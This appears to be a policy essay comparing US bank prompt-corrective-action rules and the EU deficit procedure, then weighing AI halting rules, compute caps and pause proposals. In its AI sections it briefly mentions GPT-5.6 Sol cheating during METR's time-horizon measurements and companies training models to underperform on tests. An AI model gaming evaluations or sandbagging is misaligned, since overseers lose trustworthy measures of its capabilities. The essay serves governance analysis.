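A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. When the capital is nearly gone, the owners have a reason to gamble, because they keep any winnings while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, covers much of the loss. In the 1980s regulators often let such banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. From 1980 to 1994, 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings and loan institutions, which specialised in home loans, closed or needed financial help. This cost $197.6 billion, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve.

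The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 72 banks struggling to meet capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* concluded in 1991 that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the cases, and proposed "tripwires" that would force a response to specific unsafe practices. Regulators objected that tripwires would take away their discretion and that the quality of a bank's management could not be quantified. GAO replied that tripwires would reduce their discretion but not remove it. Congress passed a version later that year, known as prompt corrective action.

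Regulators sort banks into five categories using several capital ratios. Two of these compare capital with risk-weighted assets. One uses total capital, and the other uses only Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with unweighted assets. The table shows the ratios in force in 2011, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), and the main consequences for banks in each category.

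| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Leverage | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | No new deposits through brokers without a waiver |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, limits on growth, no dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay, and at least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale or the dismissal of managers |
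| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | – | – | Closure |

Missing one ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category. A bank with 9% total capital, 6% Tier 1 and 3.5% leverage is undercapitalised. The mandatory restrictions then apply at once, without any decision by a regulator.

The law is most specific about the last category, critically undercapitalised banks. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12*, the supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver to take over the bank, or a conservator if the FDIC agrees. It may do something else only if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC agrees. Each exception lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor makes the case again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised in the quarter that begins 270 days after it reached that level, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. The bank can avoid this only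 if it has positive net worth, is following its plan, has profits or rising earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans, and the heads of the supervising agency and the FDIC certify that it is viable. Regulators cannot set the critical level below 2%.

### Prompt closures, heavy losses

The years after the savings-and-loan crisis were a weak test of the rule. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and no bank failed from June 2004 to January 2007. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, partly credited the rule, but GAO points out that a growing economy had kept banks healthy and left the rule largely untested. Savings institutions that already had an approved recovery plan were also exempt from its toughest parts until July 1994.

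The real test came in the financial crisis, when regulators closed 105 of the 117 critically undercapitalised banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days, well short of the 270-day limit. Regulators told the Offices of Inspector General that the requirement was useful because it drew a "bright line" that state regulators and bankers easily understood. GAO heard that it helped state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to wait, and that the advance notice let potential buyers study a failing bank and bid more for it. Banks also tended to keep a margin above the required ratios, unlike the French firms that cluster just below 50 employees.

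The rule did much less to limit losses to the deposit insurance fund, which was its main purpose. GAO counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the fund money. Only 30 were open, adequately capitalised and off the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of the period. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had gone through the rule's process and 29.1% for the 25 that failed without it. After GAO allowed for differences in the banks' condition, the process was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

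Losses were also higher than before the rule existed. The inspectors general put them at 25.0% of failed institutions' assets in 2006–2010, compared with 20.6% in 1980–1994. The FDIC warned that the recent figures were estimates that could change over five to ten years. The later downturn was also much more sudden, so the comparison does not show that the rule increased losses. But some of the rule's supporters had expected losses close to zero.

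### Why the bank rule acted late

A bank's reported capital falls only after the bank admits that its loans have gone bad, and banks are slow to admit it. When the FDIC had the assets of 190 failed banks valued, the median bank's assets were worth 36% less than its books showed. Nearly all of the 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010 had comfortably exceeded the "well capitalised" level a year before they failed.

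The timetable for the middle categories was too slow. An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a recovery plan, and its supervisor then has 60 days to rule on it. In the failures that the inspectors general reviewed, the median bank became undercapitalised 107 days before it failed, so if the bank and its supervisor used all 105 days, about two were left to carry out the plan.

Many banks also skipped categories. Of 108 failed banks, only 22 passed through all three of the lowest categories, while 41 passed through two and 45 through one. Of those 45, 20 dropped straight from adequate capital or better to the critical level, the last category. The other 25 must have failed without reaching that level, so at least 23% of the 108 never reached it. GAO found that 25 other banks bypassed the process completely, including Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American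 history. Some banks ran out of cash while their reported capital still looked sufficient.

Economists had warned about this in the 1990s. GAO cites a 1995 study by David Jones and Kathleen Kuester King, who found that most banks at significant risk of failure in 1984–1989 would not have counted as undercapitalised under the new rule. A year later, in a paper subtitled "Too Little, Too Late", Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that examiners usually knew about a bank's problems before its capital ratios triggered the rule. In the recent crisis, examiners gave the median failed bank one of their two worst ratings 275 days before it failed, more than five months before it became undercapitalised.

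Better indicators than capital were available. GAO built a statistical model from earnings, bad loans, easily sold assets, unstable funding and the concentration of lending. For banks that later failed without entering the process, the model put the chance of failure within a year at about 20% in early 2008, compared with 3% for healthy banks. GAO asked regulators to consider adding a trigger other than capital, but acknowledged that an earlier trigger would produce more false alarms. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) suggests the nonperforming asset coverage ratio, which takes account of bad loans as well as capital.

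Congress had tried to include earlier triggers through a companion provision in the 1991 law, which required numerical standards for asset quality and earnings. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the numerical requirement, and regulators then issued general guidelines. The FDIC used the provision twice between 2006 and 2010, and the Comptroller's office used it for 21 banks up to March 2010. Regulators said other tools were faster and just as effective, and 86% of the undercapitalised banks that the inspectors general sampled had faced formal enforcement action. But GAO found that such action was inconsistent and in many cases came in the last days before a bank failed or fell into the lower categories, or not at all.

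Regulators also treated the largest banks differently, using emergency powers to help some of them, including Citigroup, because they feared that a failure would destabilize the whole banking system. The banks that failed after going through the process were mostly small, with median assets of $263 million, so the record of prompt closure comes mainly from small banks.

### The European deficit procedure

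The EU's excessive deficit procedure applies when a government's annual deficit exceeds 3% of GDP. It has these main steps:

1. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, decides on a proposal from the European Commission whether the deficit is excessive.
2. The Council recommends how to correct it, usually with a deadline.
3. The government has up to six months to act.
4. If it does too little, the Council can formally find that it has taken "no effective action".
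5. The Council can then set a new path and deadline, and may impose sanctions.

The sanctions for euro area countries include a fine of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months, according to the Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure*. Under earlier rules, the fine was normally a single payment of 0.2% of GDP.

The procedure came closest to a fine in 2016, with Spain and Portugal. Spain's first deadline for correcting its deficit, set in 2009, was 2012. The Council moved it to 2013, then 2014, then 2016. Portugal's moved from 2013 to 2014 and then to 2015. These dates come from PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016), which reprints the Council's account. Patience was understandable, since both countries had been through a deep recession and needed international loans. But on 12 July 2016 the Council found that neither had taken effective action. According to the Council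 of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016), this finding triggered sanctions, and the Commission had 20 days to recommend a fine.

Portugal asked for its fine to be set at zero, and the Commission proposed cancelling the fines for both Portugal and Spain. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) cancels Portugal's fine, which would have been €358.7 million. The ministers found no exceptional economic circumstances that would excuse Portugal, and they did not accept that a fine of this size would stop it from correcting its deficit. They still cancelled the fine, citing Portugal's earlier budget cuts and reforms and its promises to do more. Spain got two more years to correct its deficit and Portugal got one.

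A fine was supposed to follow from the July finding, but the Commission could propose cancelling it, and that proposal would stand unless ministers reversed it. Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal* reports that Peter Kazimír, who chaired the finance ministers, acknowledged that they did not want to reverse it. The automatic part of the procedure therefore protected the lenient outcome.

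### Deficit fines since 2016

As of November 2026, the EU had never fined a member state under its excessive deficit procedure, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring*. Ten countries were then subject to the procedure, and the Commission was taking no further steps against eight of them, The Brussels Times reported in *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*.

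Belgium is one of the eight. The Commission expects its deficit to be 5.7% of GDP in 2028 without policy changes, tied with France's for the highest in the euro area. Belgium still counts as complying because the Commission now judges whether a government's spending grows faster than an agreed path. Belgium's spending is due to exceed that path in 2027, but an allowance for military spending covers the excess. A government can therefore meet the conditions of its step while the problem that put it there gets worse.

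Bulgaria could become the first country to pay a fine under the EU's spending rules. Its public broadcaster, BNT, reported on 24 November that the Commission had recommended a fine of 0.02% of GDP and that ministers would decide on 11 December (*ЕК препоръча на България да бъде наложена глоба за неизпълнение на процедурата*). In the remarks BNT quotes, however, the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said only that a finding of no effective action would open the way to a fine. Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* mentions only a revised path and the suspension of some EU funds as possible next steps.

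The fine would be about €25 million every six months, according to Vesti.bg's *Европейската комисия затяга мерките срещу България заради дефицита*. At that rate, Bulgaria would take five years to pay as large a share of its GDP as the single fine that Portugal avoided. Ministers may find a small fine easier to approve, but it also gives a government less reason to change its budget. The procedure has moved faster this time. The Commission recommended opening it for Bulgaria only in June 2026, whereas Spain had been subject to it for seven years before the Council found that it had not taken effective action.

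### What went with action at the last rung

| | Bank rule | Deficit procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Capital ratios, reported every quarter | Deficit above 3% of GDP, then spending growth against an agreed path |
| Default at the last rung | Closure within 90 days | In 2016, whatever the Commission proposed |
| Decider | The bank's supervisor, with the FDIC's agreement for any exception | Ministers of the member states, on a proposal from the Commission |
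| Delay | At most 129 days, in 2006–2010 | Spain's deadline moved by six years |
| Use of the last rung | 117 of 117 banks closed | No fines |

The difference probably has more to do with the default than with the precision of the indicator, since a deficit is a number too, and both numbers are open to argument. A bank supervisor that wanted to wait had to write down its reasons, persuade the FDIC, and do both again within 90 days. European ministers who wanted to wait in 2016 only had to let the Commission's proposal stand.

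The decision-makers also had different interests. If a bank supervisor delays, the FDIC may have to pay for the larger loss, so its agreement is a real check. By law, a government watchdog must also publish a review whenever a failure causes a large loss. European ministers judge one another's governments, and any of them may need leniency later.

Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. The best evidence comes from comparing decisions made under the bank rule, where the same regulators dealt with the same banks in the same crisis. They acted on time when the law set a date and less consistently when it left them a choice. For example, they could move a bank into a lower category for unsafe practices, regardless of its capital, but only the Comptroller's office did so, and only twice in more than four years. However, closing a critically undercapitalised bank was also an easier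 decision, because a bank that reached this last category was usually beyond saving. This may explain some of the promptness.

### How far the lessons carry to AI

More than 8,000 institutions reported their capital to bank regulators every quarter using a common measure, but it lagged behind the danger and misled the regulators. Frontier AI has no comparable measure, as METR's trouble in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A closure rule copied from banking would need one that developers and regulators accepted in advance, and even a good measure could lag. An AI ladder might work better if it tied mandatory action to several early signs, as GAO wanted for banks, and kept those triggers numerical, because regulators made little use of the bank provision after Congress removed its numbers.

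Regulators also know how to close a bank. The FDIC takes it over, protects insured deposits, and sells the loans and branches, often to another bank. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for a frontier developer. Someone would have to decide who holds the model's weights, which computing jobs stop, whether customers keep access to older models, and how an inspector confirms that no copy is still running. FDIC officials told GAO that state regulators had closed few banks since the savings-and-loan crisis, which made a written procedure more valuable. An AI agency would have even less experience, so it would need to write and practise the procedure before the first halt. Otherwise, nobody would know how to enforce the deadline set by a default-to-pause rule.

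A more basic difference is how much the firm is worth when the rule applies. A bank at its last rung has almost no capital left, so its owners have little to defend. A developer whose model has just reached a halt level may be more valuable than ever, and its customers, investors and perhaps its government will want it to continue. In that respect it is more like the large banks that got help in 2008 than the small ones that regulators closed. There are also only a few such developers, so a regulator could not get used to acting on minor cases first.

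Domestic law would still give an AI agency authority over the firm it is judging, which European ministers lack over one another's governments. Congress could set a date for a halt and require any exception to have written reasons, a second agency's consent and an expiry date. A treaty between the United States and China would be closer to the deficit procedure, because each government would be judging a powerful equal and could expect to need leniency itself. If the treaty let either government propose a waiver that stood unless the other side overturned it, the last rung could be waived, as Portugal's fine was.

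## Would a single line, a cap on inputs or an immediate stop work better?

A ladder of triggers requires many contestable decisions, and the alternatives are meant to require fewer. Some people would set a single numerical threshold for halting. Others would limit the computing power that companies use to improve their models, whatever those models can do. The most demanding proposals would stop the training of stronger models now, by agreement between the United States and China.

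### A halt at two months

The critic of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold would halt development when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. Nobody would have to judge the safeguards first, and companies, investors and the public could see how close models were to that limit.

In the discussion that followed the proposal, one supporter agreed that a pause now would be ideal but thought a future red line would be more politically acceptable. That is plausible, because nobody would have to idle chips this year. A company that sees a 30% chance of reaching the line within three years can expect the promise to cost about 30% as much as an equally long stop now. Someone who thinks AI progress will stall would expect to give up nothing by agreeing. Nobody yet knows which company or country will reach the line first, so it is harder to object that the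 rule favours a rival.

These advantages fade as the line gets nearer. The 30% rises towards 100%, and the leading company knows that it is the leader, which gives it a strong reason to reopen the question. Anthropic did so in February when it dropped its entry-level researcher threshold.

A single line also requires someone to interpret the measurements. In June 2026 METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. If horizons double every 89 days, each result gives a different date for a halt set at two months of skilled work, or about 334 hours.

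| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon in June 2026 | Two-month line reached |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | September 2027 |
| Not at all | 71 hours | January 2027 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | July 2026 or earlier |

The independent body would have to choose a row before it could apply the single line, and companies and testers would argue over that choice when a company had the most to lose. With a lower rung at, say, 10 hours, they would have had the argument earlier, when losing it meant some extra testing.

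*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) avoids the problem by capping the computing power used in training. It argues that capability tests miss dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a developer can count operations exactly and a regulator can act before the model exists. But better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, so a fixed ceiling soon becomes too loose. The paper proposes that an expert panel revise the ceiling whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less computing power. That brings capability tests back in, though a mistake in them would change the ceiling rather than directly decide whether a company must stop.

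People also disagree about whether a later line is safer. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, lists two reasons people give for waiting: AI will not be catastrophically dangerous until it reaches human level, and human-level AI will help with safety research. Dickens expects pausing then to be harder than pausing as soon as possible. *AI breakout time*, the proposal for a treaty margin of two to three years, supports the same conclusion. Because stronger models speed up work on their successors, a government that breaks a late pause needs less time to reach dangerous AI than one that breaks an early pause.

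The mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also favours an early pause. A 12-month pause at the start of the modelled period adds 0.028 to total exposure to risk, because the existing AI model is still running, but reduces later exposure by 0.201, about seven times as much. The reduction occurs because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer catches up quickly afterwards and spends less time in the dangerous stages. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises total exposure. The result assumes that the risk of each advance grows only in proportion to its speed. If risk grows faster than that, the quick catch-up could make things worse, and the AI Futures Project has warned that computing power left unused under an agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

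### Minimum shares of computing power

The AI Futures Project would limit the computing power that frontier companies use to make their models more capable. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. A company with 100,000 chips could therefore use at most 5,000, or 5%, to make its models more capable. The group assumes the safety research would also yield some capability gains, worth about another 5%.

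The best argument for a cap on inputs is that an auditor can check it without deciding whether any model is dangerous. Auditors with employee-like access would check a company's claims about its chips against how they were used. Companies could try to turn customer work into research, for instance by having an outside firm generate training data and sell it back, so the group would bar them from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh, but would prefer to have auditors as well. Devices that monitor traffic inside data centres could come later.

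Requiring publication serves the same purpose for the safety share. Most research improves both safety and capability, so a regulator would struggle to separate the two. A company that has to publish everything from the safety share gains little by hiding capability research in it, since it would pay for the chips and its rivals would get the results. But a company that must publish its code will keep its best code out of the experiments, which makes the research less relevant to its real models. The group would start at 5%, allow pre-approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and raise the share once the rule seemed to work.

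The group itself has reservations about a constant share, which adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak and the time is least useful. It also gives a company no particular reason to withdraw a model that staff have caught misbehaving.

A cap set as a share of computing power also loosens as a company grows. Suppose a developer spends half its computing power on research, and the rule cuts this to an effective 10%. If its total computing power triples every year, in about a year and a half it will have as much for research as before. To counter this, the AI Futures Project would adjust the minimums as models improve, measuring improvement with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. It would also watch for companies that train models to do badly on the tests. With those adjustments, the cap has an indicator and several settings,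 so it begins to resemble a ladder whose remedies are easier to audit.

In one respect, the group's plan reverses the order of a ladder. If dangerous capabilities seemed close, the group would use its simplest option as a stopgap and require companies to devote all their computing power to serving customers, which amounts to a pause. More finely tuned rules would follow as regulators became able to run them.

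### The superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes stopping well before any dangerous level. The institute is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about four times the 10^24 limit to train its R1 model, and today's leading models may have taken about a thousand times the limit. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

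Supporters of an immediate stop give two reasons not to wait and pause later. First, nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a later limit may come after the danger. Second, inspectors need to control only training until a dangerous model exists. After that, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), they would have to monitor what people use AI for, including on any small cluster able to run the model.

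The agreement also bans some research, which Scher and colleagues regret but think unavoidable. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, in a little over six years a run of 10^24 operations would match a run of 10^27 today. To compensate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and below one after three. A single invention can also bring as much progress as two average years, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, apparently did.

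Checking research is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having inspectors review the code of permitted training runs and using automated filters to look for banned research in people's requests to models. But these checks only work on monitored chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would need to monitor almost every relevant cluster. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, ask whether every such policy has a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police.

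People who prefer levels object mainly to how much the agreement would sacrifice if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Its designers acknowledge that it gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that it imposes costs on industry and financial markets. It might last for decades. The possible conditions for lifting it include a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years and an established consensus about which methods work on superintelligence. Even if the danger were exaggerated, proving it to that standard would take a long time.

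Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is far above the risk governments accept from other technologies. They also admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and they propose a staged route that starts with transparency and confidence-building between governments. Their stages resemble a ladder, except that each new stage depends on how much governments are willing to do rather than on what models can do.

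### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed building the stop into the hardware. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Three of them write in Mint that this would exploit one of the most concentrated supply chains in the world. The chain depends on ASML, whose chip-printing machines need mirrors from a single German supplier.

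Customers could go on using AI, so the pause would cost the economy less than shutting data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes how chips keep piling up during an ordinary pause, so that a country that secretly resumes can reach the frontier faster each year. This pause would limit that problem, because the stock of chips able to train would shrink as owners replaced them.

Until then, someone would have to find and watch the existing ones. William Fithian, a statistician among the authors, told Nautilus that such expensive equipment leaves records of manufacture, sale and tax deductions. He estimates that OpenAI needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, someone hiding 10,000 chips would need three to five years for a similar run. But if algorithms kept getting three times as efficient each year, a similar run started two years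 later would take about five months. The authors acknowledge that the length of the pause depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. They suggest internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips in the open, and do not propose the research bans in the superintelligence agreement.

Chips of this kind already exist on a small scale. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the start-up Taalas has built Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, permanently into a chip and claims it runs 74 times as fast as on Nvidia's H200, though nobody had independently tested this. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips. A model built into a chip cannot be corrected, so any flaw in it lasts as long as the chip. The proposal avoids repeated safety judgments, but somebody still has to make a very consequential one when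 choosing which models to approve.

The paper acknowledges that governments would also need a thorough census of existing chips and enough patience to keep cooperating, and that regulators would have to stop the companies behind the approved models from exploiting a protected monopoly.

### What levels offer

Graduated triggers cost less than an immediate stop when a warning is false. Suppose a developer gets five warnings, of which one is real. If each leads to $50 million of extra testing and only the real one leads to a $3 billion halt, the total is $3.25 billion. If every warning triggers the halt, the total is $15 billion. A single line set higher would cause fewer false alarms but give no advance notice. The saving from graduated triggers is worthwhile only if the real warning leaves enough time to move through the levels to a halt, which is far from certain when capability doubles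 every 89 days.

How much this matters depends on how likely false warnings are. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, found it unclear how much automation was speeding up AI research, and thought that shortages of computing power or data might hold progress to its current rate. METR's November findings at Anthropic weaken that doubt without removing it. Fist, Khan and several colleagues still wanted preparation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they judged each idea partly by whether it would be cheap or useful even if automated research proved unlikely. They would set thresholds now and move companies' resources only if someone crossed them.

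Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow down aggressively today, but they all want to try a moderate slowdown immediately so that institutions learn how to run one. A trial could also expose loopholes while the stakes are low.

Preparation could make an eventual stop much less disruptive. The group thinks the US government could slow its own companies now with little setup. An unprepared stop between countries might require each to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because neither could show the other what the chips were doing. With the right equipment in place to check chip use, they could keep serving customers. In its report, the Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare such checks.

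Finally, a conditional brake attracts people who would reject an immediate stop. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nathan Lambert, an AI writer, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, but he still prefers pacing to a pause. His doubt about measurement counts against ladders at least as much as against a single line.

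### What the disagreement turns on

The answer depends largely on how close dangerous capabilities are. Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that aggressive slowing would be good when coding is fully automated, and their median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. If it comes in 2027, a law that introduces one rung a year will be far too slow, and even a cap on inputs may need to start at its strictest setting. If it comes in the 2030s, an immediate stop would give up years of benefits that a ladder would have kept.

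The choice between levels and caps depends mostly on whether anyone can judge if safeguards are adequate. People who think assessors will soon be able to do this have reason to prefer levels, because a developer can then earn the right to continue. People who doubt it prefer rules about chips and model ages. But the stricter proposals mostly postpone the judgment. Scher and colleagues would need it before ending their agreement, and a company that stopped at the two-month line would need it before starting again.

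Estimates of how quickly Chinese companies would catch up differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, while the AI Futures Project estimates about a year. The newsletter ChinaTalk puts the present gap at six or seven months, or thirteen to fourteen if Chinese developers could not copy American advances. It relies partly on an estimate that American companies' sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives them a lead of about 13 months. If every halving has the same effect, halving research computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months, and cutting it from 50% to 10% would shorten the lead by about seven and a half. That is slightly more than the present gap, but Chinese developers would also have fewer American advances to copy, so ChinaTalk expects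 limits on inputs to shrink the lead without ending it. The proposal for a hardwired ten-year pause is different because it assumes that both countries want one.

It is unclear whether China would want it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, and that China does not obviously behave in public as if it were in one. But International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers reject the American companies' calls for a slowdown and prefer targeted safeguards. Suspicion of the companies' motives is another obstacle. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's June call came days after it had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing.

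People also disagree about whether small steps build political will or use it up. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing early sets a precedent that makes later slowing easier. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) starts with an even smaller step, in which each laboratory publishes its decisions, who has the power to make them, and its own line. No laboratory can slow the others, but any of them could publish these next week without permission. The opposite worry is that voters who want a pause will get a reporting rule and be told the problem is under control. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that voters already want a pause on AI itself, and that the way to get one is to target the chips.

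Others think disasters, not steps in either direction, create the will to act. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. In an interview that Shapira published as *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into a direct deal, and says that the technology to verify it does not exist yet. The events of 2026 partly support him. The participants in ModelTalk credit the Hugging Face attack with reaching a public that years of warnings about extinction had not. If he is right, governments may suddenly be willing to stop AI development without being able to check that anyone has stopped.
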